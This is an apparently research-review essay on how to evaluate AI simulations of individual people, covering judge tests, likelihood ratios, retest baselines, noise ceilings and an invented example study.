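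The models in these conversation studies are well behind the best current ones, so a simulation built today might be harder to detect.

### What simulations get right and wrong

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests models on separate parts of a person's way of writing. Models received examples of someone's past messages, then either picked that person's next reply from four options or wrote a reply for another model to assess. The test covers social media posts, messages on the chat service Telegram and characters from novels. In the social media part, where the three wrong options were real replies by other users, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the correct reply 53.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

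Over the whole test, models did best at matching a person's choice of words and keeping their opinions consistent, and worst at tone and recalling facts from the person's history. The paper's conclusion lists unstable opinions among the models' main failings, but its scores don't support that. The conclusion and the scores could still both be right, because choosing one reply that fits a person's past opinions is easier than holding to those opinions through a long argument.

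Du and colleagues also report that models fall short of humans. On 50 of the social media items, three human annotators averaged 64%, while GPT-5 scored 60%. The gap is two items, and the annotators knew the writers only from their past posts.

How developers supply personal data affects which parts of the person a simulation captures. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on old messages mainly improved the style of everyday chat, while looking up relevant messages helped more with opinions and preferences, and combining the two worked best. Shi and colleagues found that adding a memory to the best fine-tuned model raised its average rating on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17, on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). On general topics the rating fell from 3.48 to 3.19, perhaps because the model sometimes brought up memories where they didn't belong. Both changes are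 small enough to be due to chance.

A simulation can also use someone's real habits in the wrong places. Judges in the study by Wellyanto and colleagues complained that the simulation used too many emojis and opened three messages with the same greeting. It also said "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, though the real man usually says it at the end. Counting how often he uses the phrase would not have revealed this mistake, because what matters is when he says it. Another judge noticed that the simulation ignored being called incompetent, when the real man would have pushed back. The simulation also failed to use a shared memory. The real man brought up New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, but the simulation was given the same exchange and did not take it up.

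People have also judged simulations of themselves. In *CogniPair* (2025), 20 people watched recordings of their own simulations on simulated speed dates. They rated the behaviour 5.6 out of 7 for fidelity and agreed with 74% of the simulations' choices. The 74% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often these people agree with their own earlier choices. In *Knowing Ourselves Through Others* (2025), participants debated simulations of their partners and of themselves. They rated their partner's simulation as accurate, but their ratings of their own did not differ significantly from neutral. People may be stricter judges of themselves, or they may not know how they come across to others.

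A reporter describes a similar experience in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*. The simulation, built from a two-hour interview using the method of Park and colleagues, didn't sound like the reporter and produced a made-up story about falling onto a table of snacks at a college party. Yet its advice to "embrace uncertainty a bit more" closely matched what the reporter had written in a journal the day before. Many people would find such advice apt, so showing the reporter someone else's simulation as well would test whether the match was specific to the reporter.

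### Likelihood ratios

Experts in authorship and speaker identification also compare samples that are never identical, such as two letters or two phone calls. They estimate how probable the difference between the samples would be if the same person produced both, then divide that by how probable it would be if different people did. The result is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the samples came from the same person, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that they did not.

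Suppose a researcher compares many of Ruth's conversations in pairs and finds that the share of messages with an emoji differs by more than 20 percentage points in 10% of the pairs. When one conversation is Ruth's and the other is her simulation's, the share differs by that much in 40% of pairs. If a conversation of unknown origin differs from one of Ruth's by more than 20 points, the likelihood ratio for Ruth over the simulation is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so a difference this large is four times as probable if the simulation wrote it. A smaller difference would give 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, which is slight evidence that Ruth wrote it. The calculation needs the same-person control because the 10% comes from pairs of Ruth's own conversations.

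Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the new odds, which can then be converted to a probability. If Ruth and her simulation were equally likely to have written the conversation, the odds were 1 to 1. They are now 1 to 4, which leaves a 20% chance that Ruth wrote it.

When cues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If the writer also mentions a trip that Ruth took with the friend, and Ruth would mention it in 60% of such conversations and her simulation in 20%, the ratio for this cue is 3. The writer then doesn't answer a remark that Ruth would leave unanswered 20% of the time and her simulation 50%, which gives a ratio of 0.4. All three cues together give a ratio of 0.25 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.3, or a 23% chance that the writer is Ruth.

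A cue that is very weak evidence in a single message can become strong evidence over a long conversation. If Ruth jokes in 30% of her messages and her simulation in 20%, each joke multiplies the likelihood ratio in Ruth's favor by 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, and each message without one multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. The ratio is only 1.3 after ten messages with three jokes, and about 17 after 100 messages with 30 jokes. At this rate it reaches 100 after about 165 messages. Wellyanto and colleagues report that the real man sent an average of just 12 messages in the rounds where judges compared him with his simulation.

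Multiplying overstates the evidence when the cues depend on each other. If Ruth and her simulation each either joked in every message of a conversation or never joked at all, the researcher would learn no more from ten jokes than from one. The combined ratio would be 1.5, instead of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Messages in real conversations are partly dependent, because mood, topic and partner affect many of them at once. Several short conversations on different days are therefore more informative than one long conversation with the same number of messages. Similarly, averaging survey answers from a single day does not remove the effect of a bad mood.

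A likelihood ratio also depends on the alternative. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played pairs of short recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener said "same" for 100% of pairs from one real speaker, 83.3% of pairs in which one recording was an AI clone of the speaker, and 11.1% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. If we treat these medians as probabilities, the verdict "same" has a likelihood ratio of about 9 when the alternative is another person but only 1.2 when it is a clone, so evidence that distinguishes a speaker from someone else may barely distinguish them from a good imitation.

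Acquaintances' verdicts in Shi and colleagues' study were weak evidence too. Acquaintances were 1.6 times as likely to say "human" about the real person as about the best simulation, and 1.9 times as likely to say "AI" about the simulation as about the real person. Several judges can do better than one if each has a separate conversation and their errors are independent. Seven "human" verdicts out of ten, which is about what the real person would get, would be 3.8 times as probable for the real person as for the simulation. Four out of ten, which is closer to what the simulation would get, would be about 7 times as probable for the simulation as for the real person.

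### When judges cannot tell

Suppose judges read one of Ruth's conversations, then a second conversation, and say whether she took part in that one too. When the second conversation is with Ruth's simulation, 70% say she did. The table shows the percentage of judges who say yes in three invented sets of results, all of which include this 70%.

| Who took part in the second conversation | First study | Second study | Third study |
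|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| Her simulation | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A friend imitating her | 25% | 68% | 25% |

In the first study, the judges can recognise an impostor and accept the simulation as often as they accept Ruth, which is good evidence that the simulation is like her in such conversations. The judges in the second study accept almost anyone, so their accepting the simulation is very weak evidence that it is like her. In the third, the simulation fools most judges, but more of them accept Ruth, so it differs from her in ways that some of them notice. The voice clones produced this third pattern.

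Text studies have come closer to the second. Wellyanto and colleagues also ran their game with people only, in ten groups of three who knew each other well. One friend imitated another while the third tried to pick out the real one, and was right in only 17 of 30 rounds. The impersonators' 13 wins don't show that they matched the people they were imitating. If judges can't reliably tell two of their friends apart in ten minutes, their failure to tell a friend from a model is weak evidence of a match. The same judges might detect the same simulation in a longer conversation.

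Judges can also prefer the imitation, which is a sign that it differs from the original. If a simulation's replies were indistinguishable from the person's, judges would choose each equally often in the long run. The strangers in Guo and colleagues' study, who preferred a simulation, were responding to a real difference, which they mistook for a sign of authenticity. Herbold and colleagues similarly reported in 2026 that AI impersonations of politicians on the BBC debate programme *Question Time* came across as more authentic and coherent than the politicians' real contributions. Herbold told 404 Media that the setting was "a bit unfair", because the politicians were speaking off the cuff while the model could draw on existing text.

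Even good judges can assess only what comes up in the conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues assigned topics that anyone could discuss and barred personal questions unrelated to them. This made it harder for judges to win by asking about trivia, such as a birthday present, but it also meant that they barely tested the simulation's memory. Private judgments may never come up. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), simulations held conversations on behalf of their owners and then rated the people they had met. The owners' ratings averaged 6.0, and the simulations' averaged 4.47. Showing the simulations their owners' past ratings raised their average to 5.71, but imitating the owner's voice did not help.

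## How to build a retest baseline that could settle the matter

Friends who judge a simulation of Ruth need a second conversation with the real Ruth for comparison, and survey researchers need a second set of her answers. How they collect that second set affects every figure in dispute.

### Designing the retest

No single wait between sessions avoids both memory of earlier answers, which raises the retest rate, and real change in the person, which lowers it. Published studies have used waits of ten days, two weeks, four weeks and two years.

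Researchers can measure the effects of memory and real change by assigning people at random to different waits before the retest. Suppose people repeat 86% of their answers after three days, 80% after two weeks and 79% after six weeks. The early drop suggests that memory, or a mood that lasts a few days, inflated the first figure. The small drop afterwards suggests little lasting change. If the rate had instead fallen to 72% by six weeks, real change would be the more likely explanation.

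Waiting longer and asking more questions also test different things. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), which proposes a programme for testing AI copies of people, treats calendar time, the number of exchanges and the variety of contexts as separate choices. Ten exchanges spread over six months mainly test whether a copy changes as the person does, while ten thousand in a week test whether it contradicts itself. Similarly, repeating 500 questions within a fortnight gives a precise estimate of Ruth's noise over that fortnight, but no information about her answers next year.

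Repeating some questions within a session helps separate momentary slips from changes between days. Half the average squared difference between two answers to the same question estimates the variance of whatever changed between them. If this is 0.30 for repeats within a session and 0.40 for repeats two weeks apart, the extra 0.10 comes from things that last for a session but not for two weeks, such as mood. People remember their earlier answers most easily within a session, so those repeats should have many other questions between them.

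Changing the wording or order of questions between sessions usually lowers Ruth's retest rate. If researchers reword the questions only for her, the comparison makes the simulation look better than it should. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* tests its models' consistency with both reworded questions and an identical prompt. A study of people can test both by rewording a random half of the questions for each participant.

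A few questions about sleep, mood and recent events let researchers check whether answers changed more often when circumstances did. But asking participants about their mood may influence their other answers, so a random half should get these questions at the end.

Researchers need at least three sessions, because with two they cannot separate noise from lasting change. A third also shows whether people answered differently the first time because the questions were new.

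Finally, the retest should cover the whole sample. Suppose 60% of people return and repeat 85% of their answers, while the other 40% would have repeated only 70%. The retest rate for everyone is 79%, but the researchers will report 85%. A simulation that matches 79% of everyone's answers will appear to fall short, with a retest ratio of 0.93 instead of 1. Some dropout is hard to avoid. In the ten-day panel used by *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, about four fifths of the respondents in the test half have a second set of answers. Repeating questions within the first session also helps, because it shows whether the people who later drop out were less consistent from the start.

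### A published retest of 13 people

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict how a particular person's opinion changes. They asked people to rate their support for a policy, such as allowing taller apartment buildings, from 1 to 10. They then described a possible outcome, such as a fall in rents, and asked people to rate their support again and to rate from 1 to 5 how much various reasons mattered. The models received the person's background and an interview on the topic, and predicted the new ratings.

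Of the 54 participants, 18 answered again after 14 days. Li and colleagues kept the 13 who passed a check on the consistency of their demographic details. They repeated 85.66% of their ratings, with a 95% interval of 80.91% to 90.40%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 68.61%, with an interval of 64.4% to 72.7%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 67.57% and GPT-5.1 scored 67.13%. Always giving the majority answer scored 58.18%, and random guessing scored 43.12%.

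The gap between the best model and the retest is 17 points. If the two uncertainties are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 11 to 23 points, so it excludes zero despite the small sample. The retest ratio is 0.80, but the model covered only 38% of the distance from the majority answer to the retest. Across the interval for the retest alone, that share ranges from 32% to 46%.

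A second task was to infer opinions that people had expressed elsewhere in the interview. The best score was 77.56%, and the retest rate was 84.84%. The gap of about 7 points has an uncertainty of about 8 points, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the two rates differ.

The interval for the update task seems to come from even fewer than 13 people. The retest rates had a standard deviation of 7.66 points across participants, and the published interval is as wide as a sample of ten people would give. With 200 people, it would shrink to about ±1.1 points, or 84.6% to 86.7%. The interval for the gap would shrink less, to between 13 and 21 points, because the model's score would still come from 54 people. Testing the model on all 200 would narrow it to between 15 and 19 points.

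The gap looks smaller than it is because the two scores are averaged differently. The retest figure appears to average each person's own rate, while the model's 68.61% pools all the ratings. Li and colleagues also report a per-person average for the model, 64.72%, which makes the gap about 21 points.

Selection is a more serious problem than sample size, and it could make the retest rate too high. People who return and describe themselves consistently may also be more consistent in their opinions. But the other 41 participants would have to repeat only about 63% of their ratings for the model to match the full sample's retest rate. That seems unlikely, though the data cannot rule it out.

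The scoring rule is another problem. Li and colleagues counted a rating as correct if it was within one point on the five-point scale or two points on the ten-point scale. A guess of 3 on the five-point scale therefore counts as correct for three of the five possible answers. When they required exact agreement, Claude's score fell to 27.36%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro became the most accurate model at 35.65%.

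A tolerance band also removes the upper bound that the retest rate places on the attainable limit. For exact agreement, the limit cannot exceed the square root of the retest rate, which would be 93% here. But suppose Ruth rates a reason 2 half the time and 4 the other half. Her two ratings are within a point of each other only 50% of the time, but a model that always predicts 3 is always within a point of her rating. With the band, the limit could therefore be anywhere from 85.66% to 100%.

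The average error does not depend on the band, and it supports the same conclusion about the models. On a five-point scale, the average error was 0.68 points for the retest and 1.17 for the best model. The lowest attainable error is between half the retest's error and all of it, or 0.34 to 0.68 points, so the best model's error was at least 0.49 points above the limit. Current models are well ahead of these and might do better.

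### Different estimates of the same limit

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they test how well AI models predict brain activity. A person's brain responds differently each time they see the same picture, so even a perfect model would miss part of the response. Neuroscientists call the best attainable score the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of estimating it, using recordings of people who saw the same images up to 80 times or watched the same television episode, and simulated recordings with a known ceiling.

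Their formulas also apply to repeated survey answers. The table is based on the reliability of 0.612 that Ahn and colleagues found in Twin-2K-500 and on the assumption that the noise is independent and equally large each time.

| Calculation | Two answers per question | Five answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate one answer with the average of the others | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Correlate one answer with the average of all, itself included | 0.90 | 0.83 |
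| True limit for predicting one answer | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| True limit for predicting the average of all the answers | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With two answers per question, the estimated limit is 0.61 if the average excludes the answer being predicted and 0.90 if it includes it. The first estimate is too low because the one remaining answer is noisy, and the second is too high because the predicted answer is partly correlated with itself. Both estimates approach the true limit as the number of repeats grows. An average is easier to predict than a single answer, so its limit is higher, and researchers have to use the limit that matches the one they are scoring against.

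When the repeats were truly alike, the most accurate method was to estimate the noise from the variance across repeats and subtract it from the total. Apart from errors due to short recordings, it recovered the true limit for averaged responses. Correlating one half of the repeats with the other worked equally well if there was an even number of repeats and all were equally noisy. For single responses, the limit lay between the two correlations in the table.

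When the underlying response differed between repeats, these methods gave only lower bounds on the true limit. Even the correlation that includes the predicted response fell below that limit with about eight or more repeats. A fifth method, which trains a regression on the other recordings and extrapolates to an unlimited number of them, also came out too low. Maier and colleagues think this may be why published models often score above limits estimated this way.

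When people change their minds between repeats of a survey, their underlying response changes. Maier and colleagues add that people may respond differently after the first presentation because the material has become familiar. They also note that noise shared between repeats, such as a lasting mood in a survey, inflates every estimate.

When only a lower bound on the limit is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting the score as an interval from the raw score to the score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. The Twin-2K-500 simulation had a correlation of 0.23, and its limit is at least 0.78 if memory did not inflate the retest. The interval therefore runs from 0.23 to 0.29, which is narrow enough that the choice of method makes little difference.

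In other cases the choice of method decides the conclusion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines models that label the emotion in a text. It measures how close a model has come to the limit, with 1 meaning no room for improvement. For the same error, this measure ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on how the limit was estimated. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports two limits, one with the participant's own judgments in the average and one without them. Those limits apply to a model that makes the same prediction for everyone, so they would be the wrong standard for a simulation of one person.

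### What to report

A report should give a simulation's raw score next to the scores of random guessing and the item-mean baseline, so that readers can see how much of the score comes from the individual and how much room is left for improvement. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six included the item-mean baseline.

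The retest rate should come from the same people, questions and scoring rule as the simulation's score. Researchers should report the attainable limit with an uncertainty interval and state its assumptions. Ahn and colleagues, for example, say that their limit assumes the noise is unrelated to the predictions. Researchers should also estimate limits for individual people where they have enough answers, because the same score can be excellent for an inconsistent person and poor for a consistent one.

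Finally, the researchers should test for systematic differences, using a margin they publish before collecting the data. They should also set the rules for excluding participants in advance, since dropping inconsistent people raises the retest rate.

### An invented study from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to know whether simulations can stand in for 300 people in a survey about local policies. They interview everyone, build the simulations, and ask 40 questions on a five-point scale in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ten of the questions appear twice in every session, in two wordings. The researchers decide in advance that an average shift of up to 0.2 points is acceptable, because a shift that small would rarely change a policy decision.

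Of the 300 people, 270 complete all three sessions. In the first session, the 30 who later drop out change their answer between the two wordings 45% of the time, compared with 38% for the others. If the dropouts' noise is larger in the same proportion, including them would raise the average noise by only about 2%.

People's deviations from the average answer have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.60 between neighbouring sessions and 0.54 between the first and third. The three-interview method therefore gives a reliability of 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.54 = 0.67 and a stability of 0.90 over two weeks. Recalculating the reliability on many random samples of the participants gives an interval of 0.61 to 0.73.

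To check whether memory is distorting these figures, the researchers retest another 100 people after four days. If nobody remembers their earlier answers, the reliability and stability imply a correlation of about 0.65, and the observed correlation is 0.66. A correlation of 0.75 would have suggested that memory was inflating the short retest and might be affecting the longer one too.

The next table shows how well each predictor matches the answers from the first session.

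| Predictor | Average squared error | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3.40 | 0 |
| Item-mean baseline | 1.00 | none |
| Person's answers from the second session | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Simulation | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Average of the person's answers from the second and third sessions | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Attainable limit | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.39) | 0.82 (0.78 to 0.85) |

By correlation, the simulation has a retest ratio of exactly 1. Its squared error is 0.07 lower than the retest's, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.10 when the researchers compare the two errors person by person. The simulation is still far from the limit, and two later questionnaires from the same people would predict their first answers better than it does.

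The simulation's error of 0.73 has three sources. Unavoidable noise accounts for 0.33. Another 0.31 comes from stable differences between people that the simulation misses. The simulated answers are also 0.3 points too low on average, and the square of that constant shift accounts for the remaining 0.09.

The 90% interval for that shift, 0.27 to 0.33 points, lies entirely outside the margin of 0.2, so the simulation fails the test even though it beats the retest. People's own answers moved by only 0.02 points between the first two sessions, which rules out a general change of opinion as the cause. The researchers can estimate the shift from half of the participants, subtract it, and repeat the test on the other half. If the simulation then passes, it is suitable for estimating average support.

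The simulation's squared error is 0.70 for both Ruth and Omar, but Ruth's own answers to a question vary between sessions with a variance of 0.60, and Omar's with a variance of 0.20. These variances include a little real change, and with 40 questions in three sessions, each is uncertain by about 16%. The squared errors are uncertain by about 0.16. Ruth's simulation may therefore already be at her limit, while Omar's is clearly not, a difference that can't be seen in the averages.

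The ten questions with two wordings test whether some of a person's inconsistency is a stable trait of that person. For each person and question, the researchers subtract the answer to one wording from the answer to the other, then remove the average effect of the wording. The remainder is the person's own reaction to the wording. These reactions correlate at 0.30 between sessions, so almost a third of their variance is stable. The simulated reactions correlate with the real ones at only 0.04.

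### Results that would favour each view

The strongest support for the retest as the fair standard would be evidence that nobody can predict a person better than their own second answer does. This is impossible under squared error when the noise is independent, but it can happen under exact agreement. Researchers can test for it by asking some people the same questions six times and checking how often the majority of the first five answers matches the sixth. In the earlier example where Ruth picks at random between two answers on 41% of the questions, the majority matches 79.5% of the time, no better than a single earlier answer. Where she is equally inconsistent on every question, it matches about 87% of the time. Finding no improvement over a single answer would support treating the retest rate as the limit, while finding an improvement would show that a better model could exceed it.

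A simulation would show decisively that a good model can beat the retest if it did so on the same people and questions, by more than the uncertainty in the comparison. The invented simulation does this on squared error. The result would be more impressive if the simulation also beat the average of several earlier answers.

Recurring reactions, like those to the two wordings, support the view that the variation is part of the person. Researchers can extend the test by giving the simulation Ruth's recorded mood and circumstances for each session, then repeating the predictions with the records shuffled between sessions. If the correct records give better predictions, some of the apparent noise depended on her mood or circumstances. Over long periods, Brunet would judge a copy by whether it matches the range of responses the person might have given, so that it "diverges from the original as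 the original would have diverged from itself".

But a simulation should not get credit for varying at random. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, common ways of making simulated people more diverse brought the correlations between their opinions closer to human ones mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. With one model, reliability fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. The paper therefore compares methods after adjusting them to the same reliability, which removes the advantage of answering at random.

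The view that a model can score within the noise and still differ systematically is right about any simulation that matches the retest but differs from people by clearly more than the margin, as in the invented study. The view would lose support if simulations that match the retest also regularly passed equivalence tests on average answers, the spread of answers, the links between answers, and reactions to changed wording.
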